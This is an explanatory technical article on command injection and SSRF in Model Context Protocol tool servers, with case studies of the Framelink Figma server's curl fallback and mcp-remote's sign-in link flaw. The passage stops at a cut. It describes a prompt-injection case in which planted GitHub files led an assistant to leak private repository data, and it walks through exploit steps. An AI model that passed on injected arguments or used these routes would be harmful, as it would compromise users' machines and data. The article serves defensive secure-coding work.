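# Input validation and avoiding shell commands in software that lets models call tools

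## How a model's tool call becomes a command or a web request

A language model only produces text, so the software around it has to fetch web pages and start programs. The software gives the model a list of functions, called tools. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured message that names the function and supplies values for its arguments. A weather tool might take the name of a city, and a tool for reading web pages takes an address. The software then runs the function and returns the result to the model.

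Programs have long had security flaws because they place a value from an outsider inside a command, a database query or a network request. With tools, the outsider's value arrives through a language model, which can pick it up from anything it reads. The two most important flaws are command injection and server-side request forgery (SSRF). In command injection, input becomes part of a command line and adds extra commands. In SSRF, input makes a program send requests to destinations that the program can reach but the attacker should not be able to, such as an administration page inside a company's network. Developers usually try input validation first, which means checking a value against rules before using it and rejecting it if it fails. Whether that helps depends on what the program does with the value after the check.

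### From the model's arguments to the handler

Many tools now share an interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes its three roles. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. Inside the host, a client manages the connection to each MCP server, the program that offers the tools. The server may run on the same machine as the host and exchange messages over standard input and output, or it may run elsewhere and communicate over HTTP.

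Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, sets out the exchange. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an `inputSchema`, which states in a notation called JSON Schema what arguments the tool takes. The model selects a tool on the strength of that information. The client then sends a `tools/call` request. For an imaginary tool named `fetch_page`, the core of the message would look like this:

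```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fetch_page",
    "arguments": { "url": "https://shop.example/search?max=$20&sort=price" }
  }
}
```

The server parses the JSON, checks the arguments against the schema if the developer has set that up, and passes them to the tool's handler, the function that does the work. The model plays no part in what the handler does. The handler receives a plain string. Parsing has removed the quotation marks that separated the string from the rest of the message, along with any protection they gave.

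The handler may then open a file, make a web request through a library in its own process, or have the operating system start another program, such as curl, which transfers data to and from URLs. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that traces these routes through the source code of MCP servers. The system starts from a tool's parameters and looks for routes that end in functions such as `child_process.exec`, `subprocess.run`, `fetch` and `requests.get`. It raises an alert only where an argument can reach one of these functions without passing a suitable defence.

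### Who can influence the arguments

A model composes a tool call's arguments from everything it has been given to read, which includes the user's request but also much that may come from strangers. Prompt injection is text in that material that leads the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Shen and colleagues say such text can appear in tool descriptions, uploaded documents and returned API responses. They also describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers obtained private data without altering any code on the developer's side. The attackers contributed malicious files to public GitHub repositories, a developer's assistant read one of the files through a GitHub tool, and the text in it led the assistant to call a second tool that took data out of private repositories.

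A host often connects to several servers at once, and the descriptions and results that one server returns enter the same context from which the model writes arguments for another. A malicious server can therefore influence a call to a legitimate one.

A tool call does not have to come from a model. A `tools/call` message looks the same whether a model, a test script or an attacker wrote it, and Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not require client and server to authenticate each other. If a server listens on a network and its developer has added no access control, anyone who can reach it can choose the arguments directly. A model's own caution therefore offers limited protection. Sun and colleagues note that a model may rewrite an argument that looks openly malicious, and their system gets past this by refining its prompts over many attempts. Someone who calls the server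 directly can skip this step because no model handles the arguments.

The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, and that applications show tool inputs to the user before sending them. This is sensible, but dangerous inputs can be hard to spot. Someone approving a page fetch sees a plausible web address, and the characters that would cause trouble also appear in ordinary addresses.

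### What a schema settles

*Exploiting MCP Servers Vulnerable to Command Injection*, by the security company Snyk, presents a small, deliberately vulnerable server that looks up packages in npm, the JavaScript package registry. Its schema, written with the validation library Zod, declares one argument, `packageName`, as `z.string()`, which accepts any string. The handler inserts the value into `npm view ${packageName}` and runs the result as a command line. Snyk then had Cursor look up a "package" whose name was a real package name followed by a second command that creates an empty file. This value satisfies the schema because it is a string.

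Real servers contain the same construction. Sun and colleagues found it in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a desktop. The handler for its file-writing tool put the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights inside its container, and the tool's description did not indicate this.

A stricter type in the schema offers limited protection. A developer can add `"format": "uri"`, but in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, MCP's default, that keyword is only an annotation unless the validator is configured to enforce it. Even when enforced, it checks only that the string has the form of a URL, not which machine the URL leads to or what another program will do with the string. Sun and colleagues observe that the protocol standardises the format of a call but does not enforce its semantic preconditions.

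The specification has required servers to "validate all tool inputs" since its first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). But its examples of validation errors are a date in the wrong format and a value out of range, which both concern only the value itself. A developer could check every input for errors of this kind and still publish a vulnerable tool like Snyk's npm tool.

### Shells, quoting and argument lists

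A shell is a program such as bash, cmd.exe or PowerShell that interprets a line of text as commands. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024), the shell first breaks the text into words and operators and groups these into commands. It then expands the words, which includes replacing variable names with their values, and sets up any redirection of input and output. Finally, it runs the program named in the line, passing it the results of this processing rather than the original text.

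A shell treats some characters as instructions rather than data. A semicolon ends one command so that another can follow. An ampersand does the same but leaves the earlier command running in the background. A pipe feeds one program's output to the next. A dollar sign introduces a variable or, with parentheses, a command whose output the shell inserts. Writers on security call any such character a "metacharacter". GNU's bash manual uses the word only for characters that separate words when unquoted, which excludes the dollar sign.

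Quoting turns off the special meanings of characters to differing degrees. Single quotes preserve every character between them but cannot contain a single quote. Double quotes disable characters such as the ampersand but leave the dollar sign, the backquote and the backslash active. The Open Group also lists characters that need quoting only in certain circumstances, such as the asterisk, the question mark and the equals sign, and warns that a later version of the standard may extend those circumstances. That makes the list a poor basis for a filter that blocks specific characters.

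Starting a program does not require a shell. On Unix-like systems, a process can have the operating system run a given file with a list of arguments. The new program receives each argument as a separate string, unchanged by any splitting or expansion.

Programming languages offer both routes, often under confusingly similar names. In Node.js, the usual runtime for JavaScript outside the browser, `exec` takes a single string and starts a shell to interpret it, while `execFile` takes a program name and an array of arguments and starts no shell by default. *Child process*, part of the official Node.js documentation, says never to pass unsanitised user input to `exec`, because metacharacters in it may trigger arbitrary commands. Turning on the `shell` option of `execFile` creates the same danger.

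In Python, the `shell` parameter of `subprocess.run` determines whether a command goes through a shell. `subprocess.run(["curl", url])` starts curl directly, because `shell` is `False` by default. `subprocess.run("curl " + url, shell=True)` passes the joined string to a shell. According to Python's *subprocess*, the manual page for the module, the library never starts a shell implicitly, so every character can pass safely to the new program, but with `shell=True` the application must quote the string correctly. On Unix-like systems, when a list is combined with `shell=True`, the shell runs the first item as the command and takes the remaining items as its own arguments, so `["curl", url]` would run curl with no URL.

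Argument lists have limits, mostly on Windows. Windows passes arguments to a new program as one string, so Python has to join the list first. Windows may also run batch files (`.bat` and `.cmd`) in a system shell even if the caller didn't request one, in which case shell rules apply to arguments that Python has not escaped. For batch files with untrusted arguments, Python's documentation suggests considering `shell=True` so that Python escapes them, although the usual advice is to avoid that setting. Node.js cannot launch batch files through `execFile`.

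On any system, passing arguments as a list protects only the call that uses the list. *Indirect uncontrolled command line*, a page in the documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, describes a case in which `execFile` safely starts a program that then passes one of its arguments to `exec`. Even without a shell, a program may read a value as one of its options, which is called argument injection.

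### The parts of a URL and the software that interprets them

A URL passes through more interpreters than most strings do. WHATWG's *URL* (2014), an early copy of the standard that browsers follow, lists a URL's components. The table shows them for a fuller version of the address above, `https://ana:secret@shop.example:8443/search?max=$20&sort=price#results`.

| Part | In the example | What acts on it |
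|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | The HTTP client, which selects a protocol. Some clients also accept `file`, which reads from the local disk |
| Username and password | `ana:secret` | The HTTP client, which sends them as credentials |
| Host | `shop.example` | The DNS resolver, which turns the name into an IP address |
| Port | `8443` | The operating system, which opens the connection |
| Path | `/search` | The remote server |
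| Query | `max=$20&sort=price` | The remote server |
| Fragment | `results` | The client alone, which does not send it |

Before any of this can happen, a URL parser has to divide up the string, and it may also change it. WHATWG has parsers decode percent-encoded characters in the host before processing it, and describes error handling in this area as sometimes "non-intuitive". In a discussion of the standard, Blok (2025) proposed a table of how parsers treat each character. Some invalid characters cause a hard error, while the parser percent-encodes others and leaves others as they are in its output. Successful parsing therefore doesn't prove that a URL was valid, and the output may differ from the input. A handler that checks the parsed URL but passes on the raw string is using a string it hasn't checked.

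If the handler builds a command line, the shell interprets the URL as shell syntax, and several characters have meanings in both. The ampersand, which by convention separates the parameters in a query, ends a command in a shell. Under the wording that Denicola (2020) reviewed for the standard, parsers encode control and non-ASCII characters in a query, plus the space, the double quotation mark, the hash sign and the angle brackets, with the apostrophe added for schemes such as `https`. They leave the ampersand and the dollar sign unencoded. In *Determine which characters need to be percent encoded*, valentin put a similar question to Mozilla's developers, who agreed that parentheses and the dollar sign need no escaping. A valid query can therefore contain every character needed to embed a command in a shell command line. Parsers also leave the apostrophe unencoded in a path, so even a URL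 between hand-written single quotes can break out of them.

A well-formed URL can also be dangerous because of where the DNS resolver and the operating system send the request. For example, `http://127.0.0.1:8080/` is as well formed as any public address, but it leads back to the machine that sends the request, so SSRF needs no metacharacter. Software can check the host before making the request, but the site can still redirect to another address, and the hostname can resolve to a new address between the check and the connection (DNS rebinding).

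### One URL, three ways of fetching it

The address in the tool call above is harmless. Someone would like to see a shop's products under twenty dollars, sorted by price, and the shop's search page happens to accept a dollar sign. A URL parser accepts `https://shop.example/search?max=$20&sort=price` and returns it unchanged. The handler might then fetch it in any of these ways:

```js
exec("curl " + url)        // a shell interprets one string
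execFile("curl", [url])    // curl receives an argument list
fetch(url)                 // no other program starts
```

On a Unix-like system, `exec` passes the command to a shell, which tries to expand the `$20` in the URL. POSIX requires braces around a parameter number of more than one digit, so the shell reads `$20` as `$2` followed by a literal `0`. `$2` is the shell's second argument. There isn't one, so `$2` expands to nothing and `max=$20` becomes `max=0`. The ampersand then ends the command, and curl starts in the background with a shortened URL. The rest of the line, `sort=price`, is a valid shell command that sets a variable named `sort`. That command succeeds, so the shell reports success even if curl fails.

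The user gets an unsorted list of free products, and the tool reports no error. Double quotes around the URL would fix half of the problem.

| Method | URL that curl or the library receives | Query that reaches the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `exec`, no quotes | `https://shop.example/search?max=0` | `max=0` |
| `exec`, double quotes | `https://shop.example/search?max=0&sort=price` | `max=0&sort=price` |
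| `execFile` | `https://shop.example/search?max=$20&sort=price` | `max=$20&sort=price` |
| `fetch` | `https://shop.example/search?max=$20&sort=price` | `max=$20&sort=price` |

This example involves no attacker, but attackers exploit the same defect. The shell ran `sort=price` because the text appeared where a command can go, and it would have run a harmful command in the same position. CodeQL's *Unsafe shell command constructed from library input* describes a function that appends an address to `wget`, another download program, and fails on ordinary special characters even without an attack. A bug report that a tool mishandles links with several parameters may therefore be the first sign of command injection.

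`execFile` and `fetch` produce the same request here, but `fetch` is the better choice. `execFile` still starts curl, which has its own options and configuration file and supports schemes other than HTTP. `fetch` is a native HTTP library, which makes the request inside the tool's own process, so there are no command-line options for a value to set. In *Spawning subprocesses smartly and securely*, Warrick generally advises using the programming language's networking features instead of calling curl. There seems to be little reason to do otherwise for a tool that only has to read a page.

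### Validation, escaping and separation

Validation is one of three defences that discussions of these flaws often confuse, though each works differently. It decides whether the program should use a value at all. It works well when the rule concerns what the value will do. For example, if `sort` may only be `price`, `name` or `date`, an allowlist (a list of permitted values, with all others refused) prevents an attacker from supplying anything else. Validation is weak when the program checks a value against one grammar and then passes it to an interpreter of another, as when a handler checks a URL and gives it to a shell. Refusing every URL that contains an ampersand or a dollar sign would keep those two characters from the shell, but `fetch_page` could then no longer fetch a large share of the web.

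Escaping accepts the value and rewrites its special characters so that an interpreter treats them as data. Each escaping method works for only one interpreter. Percent-encoding is for URL parsers, and a string that is safe inside JSON may be unsafe in bash. Python's `shlex.quote` escapes a string for Unix shells. The Python bug report *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS* shows that a developer can apply the function correctly on Windows and still have the shell there start a second program.

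Separation keeps the value out of the text that an interpreter parses. An argument list does this, so the developer no longer has to know which characters are dangerous. *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* compares it to a parameterised database query, in which the database receives the query and the user's values separately. A native HTTP library goes further by removing both the shell and the external program. *CWE-78*, a secure-coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives an example in which Python code replaces a call to the search program `find`. The guide acknowledges that the attack fails because `find` no longer runs, and that the corrected code does not really neutralise the untrusted data.

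Separation does not prevent SSRF, however, because the handler must act on the destination in the URL and so cannot treat it as inert data. `fetch` will connect to `127.0.0.1` as readily as to a public website. Only a rule about permitted destinations can prevent this, and it must apply to the address the program actually connects to. `fetch_page` therefore needs both a native library, to keep its argument away from a shell, and validation that goes beyond checking that the URL is well formed.

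## Framelink's Figma server and its curl fallback

One function in Framelink's Figma MCP server has used all three ways of fetching a URL over its history. Figma is a web application for designing user interfaces. Developers install the server from npm as `figma-developer-mcp`. It requests a design from Figma's API and reduces the reply to a short description of layout and styling, so that a coding agent such as Cursor can write code to match the design.

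The project started in February 2025. *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server*, the security company Imperva's disclosure of the flaw now listed as CVE-2025-53967, reports more than 10,000 GitHub stars, 600,000 total downloads and over 100,000 downloads a month. Koi's *Command Injection Flaw in Framelink Figma MCP Server* puts the total at nearly a million. npm's *figma-developer-mcp* page showed 35,414 downloads a week at version 0.5.0, which contained the flaw. DepScope's *figma-developer-mcp* page shows 60,565 a week for version 0.11.0, so the disclosure doesn't seem to have deterred users. Automated builds download packages repeatedly, so the number of people at risk was far smaller than these figures.

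### A second route for corporate networks

The server makes its requests with `fetch`, which can fail inside companies that send all web traffic through a proxy. Version 0.4.0 therefore added what the changelog in Glama's *figma-developer-mcp* calls a "curl fallback to make API requests more robust in corporate environments". (Glama is a directory of MCP servers that also displays their source code.) Simplified and with some names changed, the function `fetchWithRetry` then worked like this:

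```js
try {
  const reply = await fetch(url, { headers });
  if (!reply.ok) throw new Error("HTTP " + reply.status);
  return await reply.json();
} catch (firstError) {
  const command = `curl ${curlOptions} ${quotedHeaders} "${url}"`;
  const result = await execAsync(command);   // exec, so a shell reads the string
  return JSON.parse(result.stdout);
}
```

Imperva says the fallback typically ran because of network problems, SSL errors or proxy restrictions. An ordinary "404 Not Found" from Figma also makes the server run curl through the shell, because the `throw` for an unsuccessful response is inside the `try` block.

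An attacker therefore didn't need a victim behind a company proxy. A file key (the string that identifies a design in Figma) containing shell syntax didn't match any real file, so Figma returned a not-found error. That error caused the server to pass the same URL to curl through a shell.

OSV's *GHSA-gxw4-4fc5-9gr5* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reproduces the project's security advisory, which describes a test that called the tool `get_figma_data` with a file key made of a dollar sign and a harmless command in parentheses. The tool returned a 404 error, but the command had run. `fetchWithRetry` logs curl's error and rethrows the one from `fetch`, so the model and the user received an error that looked like the result of a mistyped file key. Only the server's log contained the curl command.

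The test also happens to compare two of the methods on the same input. `fetch` received the dangerous string first and harmlessly sent it to Figma as part of a web address.

### How an attacker could reach the function

The server can communicate over HTTP or over standard input and output. In HTTP mode, its code called `app.listen()`, from the web framework Express, without a hostname. Express then accepts connections on every network interface, although a developer may assume that only programs on the same machine can connect. A client needed a session ID to call a tool, but the server issued one to anyone who asked. Someone on the same public Wi-Fi, or in control of another computer on the office network, could send the tool call directly.

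DNS rebinding extended this to attackers elsewhere on the internet. A browser lets a page's script exchange data freely with the host the page came from, which it identifies by name. An attacker can serve a page from a hostname they control and then point the name at `127.0.0.1`. The browser still treats the script's next request as going to the page's own host, but it reaches the MCP server on the visitor's machine. The victim only has to open the page. Koi had warned in April 2025 that Chrome extensions could also reach local MCP servers without authentication.

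When the server uses standard input and output, it has no port for an attacker to connect to, so the remaining route is prompt injection. In the advisory's demonstration, a user typed a request containing the malicious file key into a code editor's chat and told the model not to remove any character from the key. This shows that a model may pass the key on unchanged, but not how often it would do so because of text planted in a document rather than a user's request. The advisory repeats the test without a model, using MCP Inspector, a program for calling tools by hand.

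The severity scores differ because the scorers assumed different attack routes. The advisory's 7.5 out of 10 is for a difficult network attack that requires a user to act. OSV's *CVE-2025-53967* (2025) gives 8.0, for an attacker on an adjacent network. Zero Day Initiative's *Framelink Figma MCP Server fetchWithRetry Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives 9.8, for an easy attack from anywhere that requires no user action. The 9.8 suits a server that its owner has exposed to the internet, but most people don't run a tool for their own code editor that way.

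### Report and repair

Imperva first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2025 and sent a full technical report on 16 July, a day after they acknowledged the contact. A public pull request exposed the details on 22 July. The maintainers merged a partial fix on 13 August and released the complete fix in version 0.6.3 on 29 September. The details were therefore public for 69 days before users could install a complete fix.

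Version 0.6.3 replaced `exec` with `execFile`, added validation of the tool's inputs and made the HTTP server listen on localhost only. The last change blocks connections from the local network but doesn't by itself stop DNS rebinding, where the connection comes from a browser on the same machine. To stop that, a server has to check the `Host` or `Origin` header of each request and refuse names it doesn't recognise. With the shell gone, an attacker who reaches the server through DNS rebinding can still call the Figma tools but can no longer add commands through the URL.

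Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting figma-developer-mcp package* (2025) credits Alessio Della Libera with finding the flaw. Two researchers at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative reported a flaw in the same function on 7 October, eight days after the fix, and their report received a second identifier, CVE-2025-15061. Anyone who counts CVEs to measure how common such flaws are may count this one twice.

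The repair also could not fix copies of the code. Glama displays another project whose `fetchWithRetry` has the same comments and curl command and still uses `exec`. A scanner that looks for vulnerable versions of `figma-developer-mcp` would miss it, because that project contains the function but not the package.

### Why a URL check would have passed

Suppose the developers had checked the URL just before starting curl:

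```js
const parsed = new URL(url);
if (parsed.protocol !== "https:" || parsed.hostname !== "api.figma.com") {
  throw new Error("Refused");
}
```

This check would never refuse a request here, because it permits one scheme and one host, and the developers set both themselves. The server's source code on Glama shows that every request starts with the constant `https://api.figma.com/v1`, to which the program adds a path such as `/files/` and the file key. An attacker controls only what comes after the constant, where a URL parser accepts nearly any character. The same check would be a respectable defence against SSRF in a tool that accepted whole URLs.

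Giving curl the parser's output instead of the raw string wouldn't help much either. The parser doesn't encode dollar signs or parentheses, and these are enough to make a shell run a command. Its percent-encoding would block both of the attacks that researchers published, so a developer who tested the fix with those two examples could easily conclude that the flaw was gone.

The double quotation marks around `${url}` stopped the ampersands in ordinary Figma URLs from ending the command, so the fallback appeared to work. The two published attacks got past the quotation marks. The one in the advisory used `$(...)`, which a shell evaluates even inside double quotes. Imperva's contained a double quotation mark, which closed the quoted text early and exposed the rest of the value to the shell.

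### A strict pattern for file keys

Validating the file key would have worked much better than validating the URL. Another Figma server, whose validation code Glama also displays, accepts a file key only if it matches `/^[a-zA-Z0-9]{20,30}$/`, which allows 20 to 30 letters and digits, none of which has a special meaning to a shell.

Checking the file key against this pattern takes one line and would have stopped both published attacks, even with the shell command unchanged. The advisory's test value is a file key. The shell syntax in Imperva's example must also have arrived as part of the file key, although it looks like part of the query string. The URL contains two question marks, and the server's own query begins at the second, after the shell syntax.

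That is a strong case for validation, but it depends on a lucky property of file keys that Figma's node IDs don't share. Node IDs identify parts of a design and also end up in the URL. The other server's pattern for them is `/^[a-zA-Z0-9:;\-]+$/`, which allows a semicolon because real node IDs can contain one. A semicolon is harmless inside double quotes, but without them it would end the curl command. The safety of node IDs would therefore depend on both the pattern and the quotation marks, with nothing in the code to show that both are needed.

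Patterns also change. According to the changelog, a contributor to Framelink's server widened its node ID pattern in version 0.5.2 to accept more formats, such as several nodes at once. Someone making that change would naturally think about Figma's formats, not bash. If safety depends on the pattern, every such edit needs a security review, but a contributor can't tell this from the pattern itself.

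Percent-encoding the file key would have worked by a similar accident. JavaScript's `encodeURIComponent`, which is meant for inserting a value into a URL, encodes the dollar sign, backquote, backslash and double quotation mark, the characters that a Unix shell still acts on inside double quotes. This protection would disappear if somebody removed the surrounding quotation marks.

Validating the file key is still worthwhile when no shell is involved. A URL parser treats `..` in a path as a step up, so a key containing dots and slashes can turn a request for a file into a request to another part of Figma's API, with the user's access token attached. Using `execFile` or `fetch` does not prevent that request, but a pattern that allows only letters and digits in the key does. Such a pattern controls how the key affects the URL, which is a proper concern of file-key validation.

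### Three designs compared

Two of the designs below are Framelink's, and the third is an alternative that does without curl. The essential line of each looks like this:

```js
// 1. Shell string
await execAsync(`curl -s -S --fail-with-body -L ${quotedHeaders.join(" ")} "${url}"`);

// 2. Argument list, as in 0.6.3
await execFileAsync("curl", ["-s", "-S", "--fail-with-body", "-L", ...headerArgs, url]);

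// 3. Native client with proxy support
await fetch(url, { headers, dispatcher: new EnvHttpProxyAgent() });
```

In the third, `fetch` and `EnvHttpProxyAgent` both come from undici, the HTTP library that Node.js's built-in `fetch` uses. `EnvHttpProxyAgent` is a dispatcher, the object that opens and manages connections, and it takes its proxy settings from environment variables. The related `ProxyAgent` takes a proxy address from the program.

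| | Shell string | `execFile` with curl | Native client |
|---|---|---|---|
| The URL is | Text within a command line | One item in a list | A value passed to a function |
| A header is | `-H "name: value"`, quoted for the shell | `-H`, then `name: value` as a separate item | A property of an object |
| Programs started | A shell, then curl | curl | None |
| Signs of failure | Exit code and error text | Exit code and error text | An exception or an HTTP status |
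| The Figma token appears in | The command line and the log | curl's arguments and the log | The server's memory |

Moving from the first design to the second requires changing the arguments as well as the function name. The old code put quotation marks around each header, and the shell removed them before curl started. Without a shell, curl would receive the marks as part of the header, so the repaired code in Glama's *fetch-with-retry.ts* omits them. It also puts the URL last. Because the URL always begins with `https://`, curl can't mistake it for an option, which is the danger in argument injection.

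This prevents command injection on systems where `execFile` starts curl directly. But the user's Figma token is still among curl's arguments, where other users of the same computer can often see it in the list of running processes. The function also logs the whole argument list, so a developer who pastes that log into a public bug report publishes the token.

The fallback also handles errors awkwardly. Its first version didn't catch them properly, so the maintainers added curl options in 0.4.3. The function still searches curl's error output for the words "error" and "fail", and it discards a complete response if a harmless warning contains either word. Another branch inserts a JavaScript object into an error message, which produces the text `[object Object]` and loses whatever Figma reported.

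Node.js also stops a program started through `exec` or `execFile` once its output exceeds one mebibyte, unless the caller raises the limit. Framelink's code didn't raise it, so the fallback would fail for any design whose description is larger than that.

The security fix left the curl fallback in place. A later revision on Glama checks the type of each error it catches but still starts curl through `execFile`.

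### What curl offered and what Node.js offers now

The developers had a real problem, and curl was a reasonable option to consider. Companies often give programs their proxy's address in environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. curl uses these without further setup, whereas Node.js's `fetch` has traditionally ignored them.

mkw reports an example in *Add proxy support for HTTPS_PROXY/https_proxy environment variables*. mcpc, a client for MCP servers, could not connect from inside the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sandbox sends all traffic through a local proxy, but `fetch` did not use the proxy and failed when it tried to look up the server's hostname itself. When a client uses an HTTP proxy, it sends the hostname to the proxy, which does the lookup.

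Certificates also cause connection failures. Some companies decrypt web traffic to inspect it, then encrypt it again under their own certificate authority. The operating system on a company laptop trusts that authority, and so do many builds of curl. Node.js comes with its own list of trusted authorities, and it rejects the connection because the company's isn't on that list.

Developers also turn to curl because they know it. API documentation is full of curl examples, and a developer can paste one into a terminal to see whether the network or the program is at fault. If curl works where `fetch` doesn't, calling curl from the program seems the obvious next step. Running curl in a terminal is harmless because the person who types the URL also owns the machine.

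Node.js can now handle the first two problems. It follows the proxy variables from version 24, and in later releases of version 22, if the user sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`. A user can add a company's certificate authority with `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, and in recent versions the `--use-system-ca` option makes Node.js trust the operating system's trusted authorities. undici's `ProxyAgent` predates Framelink's first release, so a native fix was possible from the start, though less convenient.

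Other MCP servers took that approach. The official server of Dynatrace, a monitoring software company, reads the proxy variables at startup and installs a `ProxyAgent` for all its requests, according to the code in Glama's *proxy-config.ts*. A GitLab server on Glama uses undici to handle proxies, extra certificate authorities and timeouts. It also has a setting that turns off certificate checks, so requests made through a native library can still be unsafe if a developer provides such an option.

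Native proxy support also has pitfalls. According to undici's documentation, a `ProxyAgent` has no effect until the program registers it or passes it to a request. Registering it globally can change how unrelated libraries in the same program behave, according to Databay, a company that sells proxy access. Databay also advises importing `fetch` and `ProxyAgent` from the same copy of undici, because the copy inside Node.js may be a different version. The setup in Sitecore's developer documentation addresses this by also replacing the global `fetch` with undici's.

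Proxy settings can also fail to reach the program that needs them. Some hosts pass only a few environment variables to the MCP servers they start, so users of those hosts have to repeat `HTTPS_PROXY` in the server's configuration. According to Anthropic's network documentation, Claude Code reads exported variables only at launch, so later changes don't affect a running session. Anthropic's proxy guide for Claude Desktop describes three parts of the product that make network connections and don't all find the proxy in the same way.

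Less common proxies are even harder to handle. In *MCP connections fail when system proxy is SOCKS via PAC on macOS*, a Cursor user describes a network that distributes its proxy settings in a PAC file, a script that selects a proxy for each address. Ordinary browsing in Cursor worked, but MCP connections failed when the script selected a SOCKS proxy, which relays connections of any kind, not only web requests. The user suspected that the MCP code rejects such entries but could not confirm it. curl supports SOCKS proxies but doesn't read PAC files, so it would have needed the proxy's address from somewhere else.

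curl also supports methods of logging in to a proxy, such as Kerberos, that undici doesn't handle by itself. For a tool that must work on such networks, `execFile` with curl may be the practical choice. Framelink's fallback made little use of this advantage. The options it passed made curl quiet, reported errors and followed redirects, and none concerned proxies or certificates. Unless a user had written a curl configuration file, the fallback gained only curl's defaults, namely the proxy variables and a different list of trusted authorities. Node.js can now supply both.

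### What the native library adds

A native library keeps values away from a shell and from curl's options, and it lets the tool work on machines without curl. Using a separate program can keep a bug in that program from compromising the tool, but only if the developer restricts what the program can do. Framelink's server started curl with all the server's permissions.

In mkw's report, the outer error message is only "fetch failed", but the error's `cause` property, which a program can read, contains the code `ENOTFOUND`, the failed operation and the hostname. Framelink's function logged the outer message and added a guess, "Likely a corporate proxy or SSL issue". If the function had checked `cause`, it could have distinguished a failed lookup from a rejected certificate and told the user which setting to change. It could also have recognised a 404 as a response from Figma that didn't need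 a second attempt.

The program can also directly set a time limit, refuse redirects, stop reading when a response grows too large and choose the IP address to connect to, which makes connection pinning possible. curl has options for much of this, but the developer has to translate each rule into command-line arguments and parse each result from text. Behind a proxy, neither curl nor `fetch` fully controls the destination, because the proxy usually looks up the hostname and opens the connection.

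A configured proxy also removes the need for a fallback. Developers seldom see their fallback code run because `fetch` works on their own network, but attackers can choose the conditions that trigger it. Framelink's later coding rules, in Glama's *Framelink MCP for Figma*, call for validation at system boundaries and advise against fallbacks for situations that can't happen in practice. The rule on fallbacks would still have permitted the curl fallback, since some corporate networks do use proxies.

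## Sign-in links that were valid URLs and ran commands

Framelink's server put a value from a caller into a shell command on the machine where the server ran. When a user signs in to a remote MCP server, the same mistake endangers the user's computer. A malicious server supplies the address of a sign-in page, and the client on the user's computer passes it to a shell. Researchers found this flaw in several popular clients in 2025. Before passing the address to a shell, mcp-remote parsed it as a URL, and Claude Code checked that it began with `http://` or `https://`.

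### How a server chooses the page that the client opens

A remote MCP server often needs to identify its users. Since March 2025, the protocol has done this with OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password.

The exchange starts when the client sends a request and the server replies "401 Unauthorized". The client then has to find out where the user should sign in. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the server can either put the address of a metadata document in a header of the 401 reply or publish the document at a standard location on its own site. Clients must support both methods.

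Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes the remaining steps. The metadata document lists one or more authorization servers, which handle sign-in. The client fetches a second document from one of these servers and reads the sign-in page's address from the `authorization_endpoint` field. It then adds its own parameters and opens the resulting URL in a browser.

An MCP client has to work with servers its developers have never heard of, so it gets the address of the sign-in page from the server, whereas a developer who adds a Google sign-in button to a website knows the address in advance. A malicious server can therefore supply a malicious address, a threat that Obsidian Security argues had never broadly existed in OAuth before. The exchange happens before the first tool call and doesn't involve a language model, so a cautious model can't prevent the attack. The user only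 has to add the server or press a sign-in button.

The official MCP library for TypeScript, the TypeScript SDK, manages the exchange until the sign-in page has to be opened, then calls `redirectToAuthorization`, a function that each client supplies. A client that runs in a browser usually opens the page with `window.open`. A desktop or command-line client has to ask the operating system, and each system has its own command for this. Python has a standard module for opening a browser, but Node.js doesn't, so developers often install a package. One of the most popular is `open`, which tens of thousands of other npm packages depend on.

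### mcp-remote and the "open" package

When remote MCP servers first appeared, many hosts could connect only to local ones. mcp-remote let these hosts use remote servers. A user added it to the host's configuration along with the remote server's address, and the host started it like any local server. mcp-remote then forwarded messages between the host and the remote server.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes the flaw listed as CVE-2025-6514, which affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Simplified, the code that handled the address looked like this:

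```js
const link = new URL(metadata.authorization_endpoint);  // in the TypeScript SDK
link.searchParams.set("response_type", "code");         // and other parameters
await open(link.toString());                            // in mcp-remote
```

This code avoids one mistake described earlier, which is checking a parsed URL and then using the raw string. The first line throws an error if the server's value isn't a URL, and otherwise `open` receives the parser's output.

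On Windows, `open` builds a PowerShell command from the word `Start` and the link in double quotation marks. It encodes the command in Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, to keep the text intact as it passes through the Windows command line. A new PowerShell process then decodes the command and interprets it like any other, so the encoding doesn't protect against anything in the link. Like bash, PowerShell evaluates `$(...)` inside double quotation marks.

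The package's documentation warns that it "does not make any security guarantees" and leaves the caller to sanitise untrusted input. That would be hard without reading the package's source code, because the dangerous characters depend on which interpreter `open` uses, which varies by operating system.

JFrog's researchers gained control in stages. They first supplied a `file:` address for a program on the victim's disk, which Windows ran, but they couldn't give it arguments. A `file:` address for a script on another machine also worked, although Windows displayed a security warning. They then put a PowerShell expression in the host part of an `http` address. PowerShell evaluated it, but they couldn't supply arguments separated by spaces, because a host can't contain a space and the parser changed each space in the path to `%20`. Finally, they tried a nonexistent scheme. The parser left the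 spaces alone, so they could run any command with any arguments.

If the user has configured a server address that begins with `http://`, an attacker who doesn't own the server can intercept the connection from the same local network and answer in the server's place. JFrog considers this likely inside organisations, where people tend to trust servers on their own network and connect to them without encryption.

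### Which characters the URL parser changes

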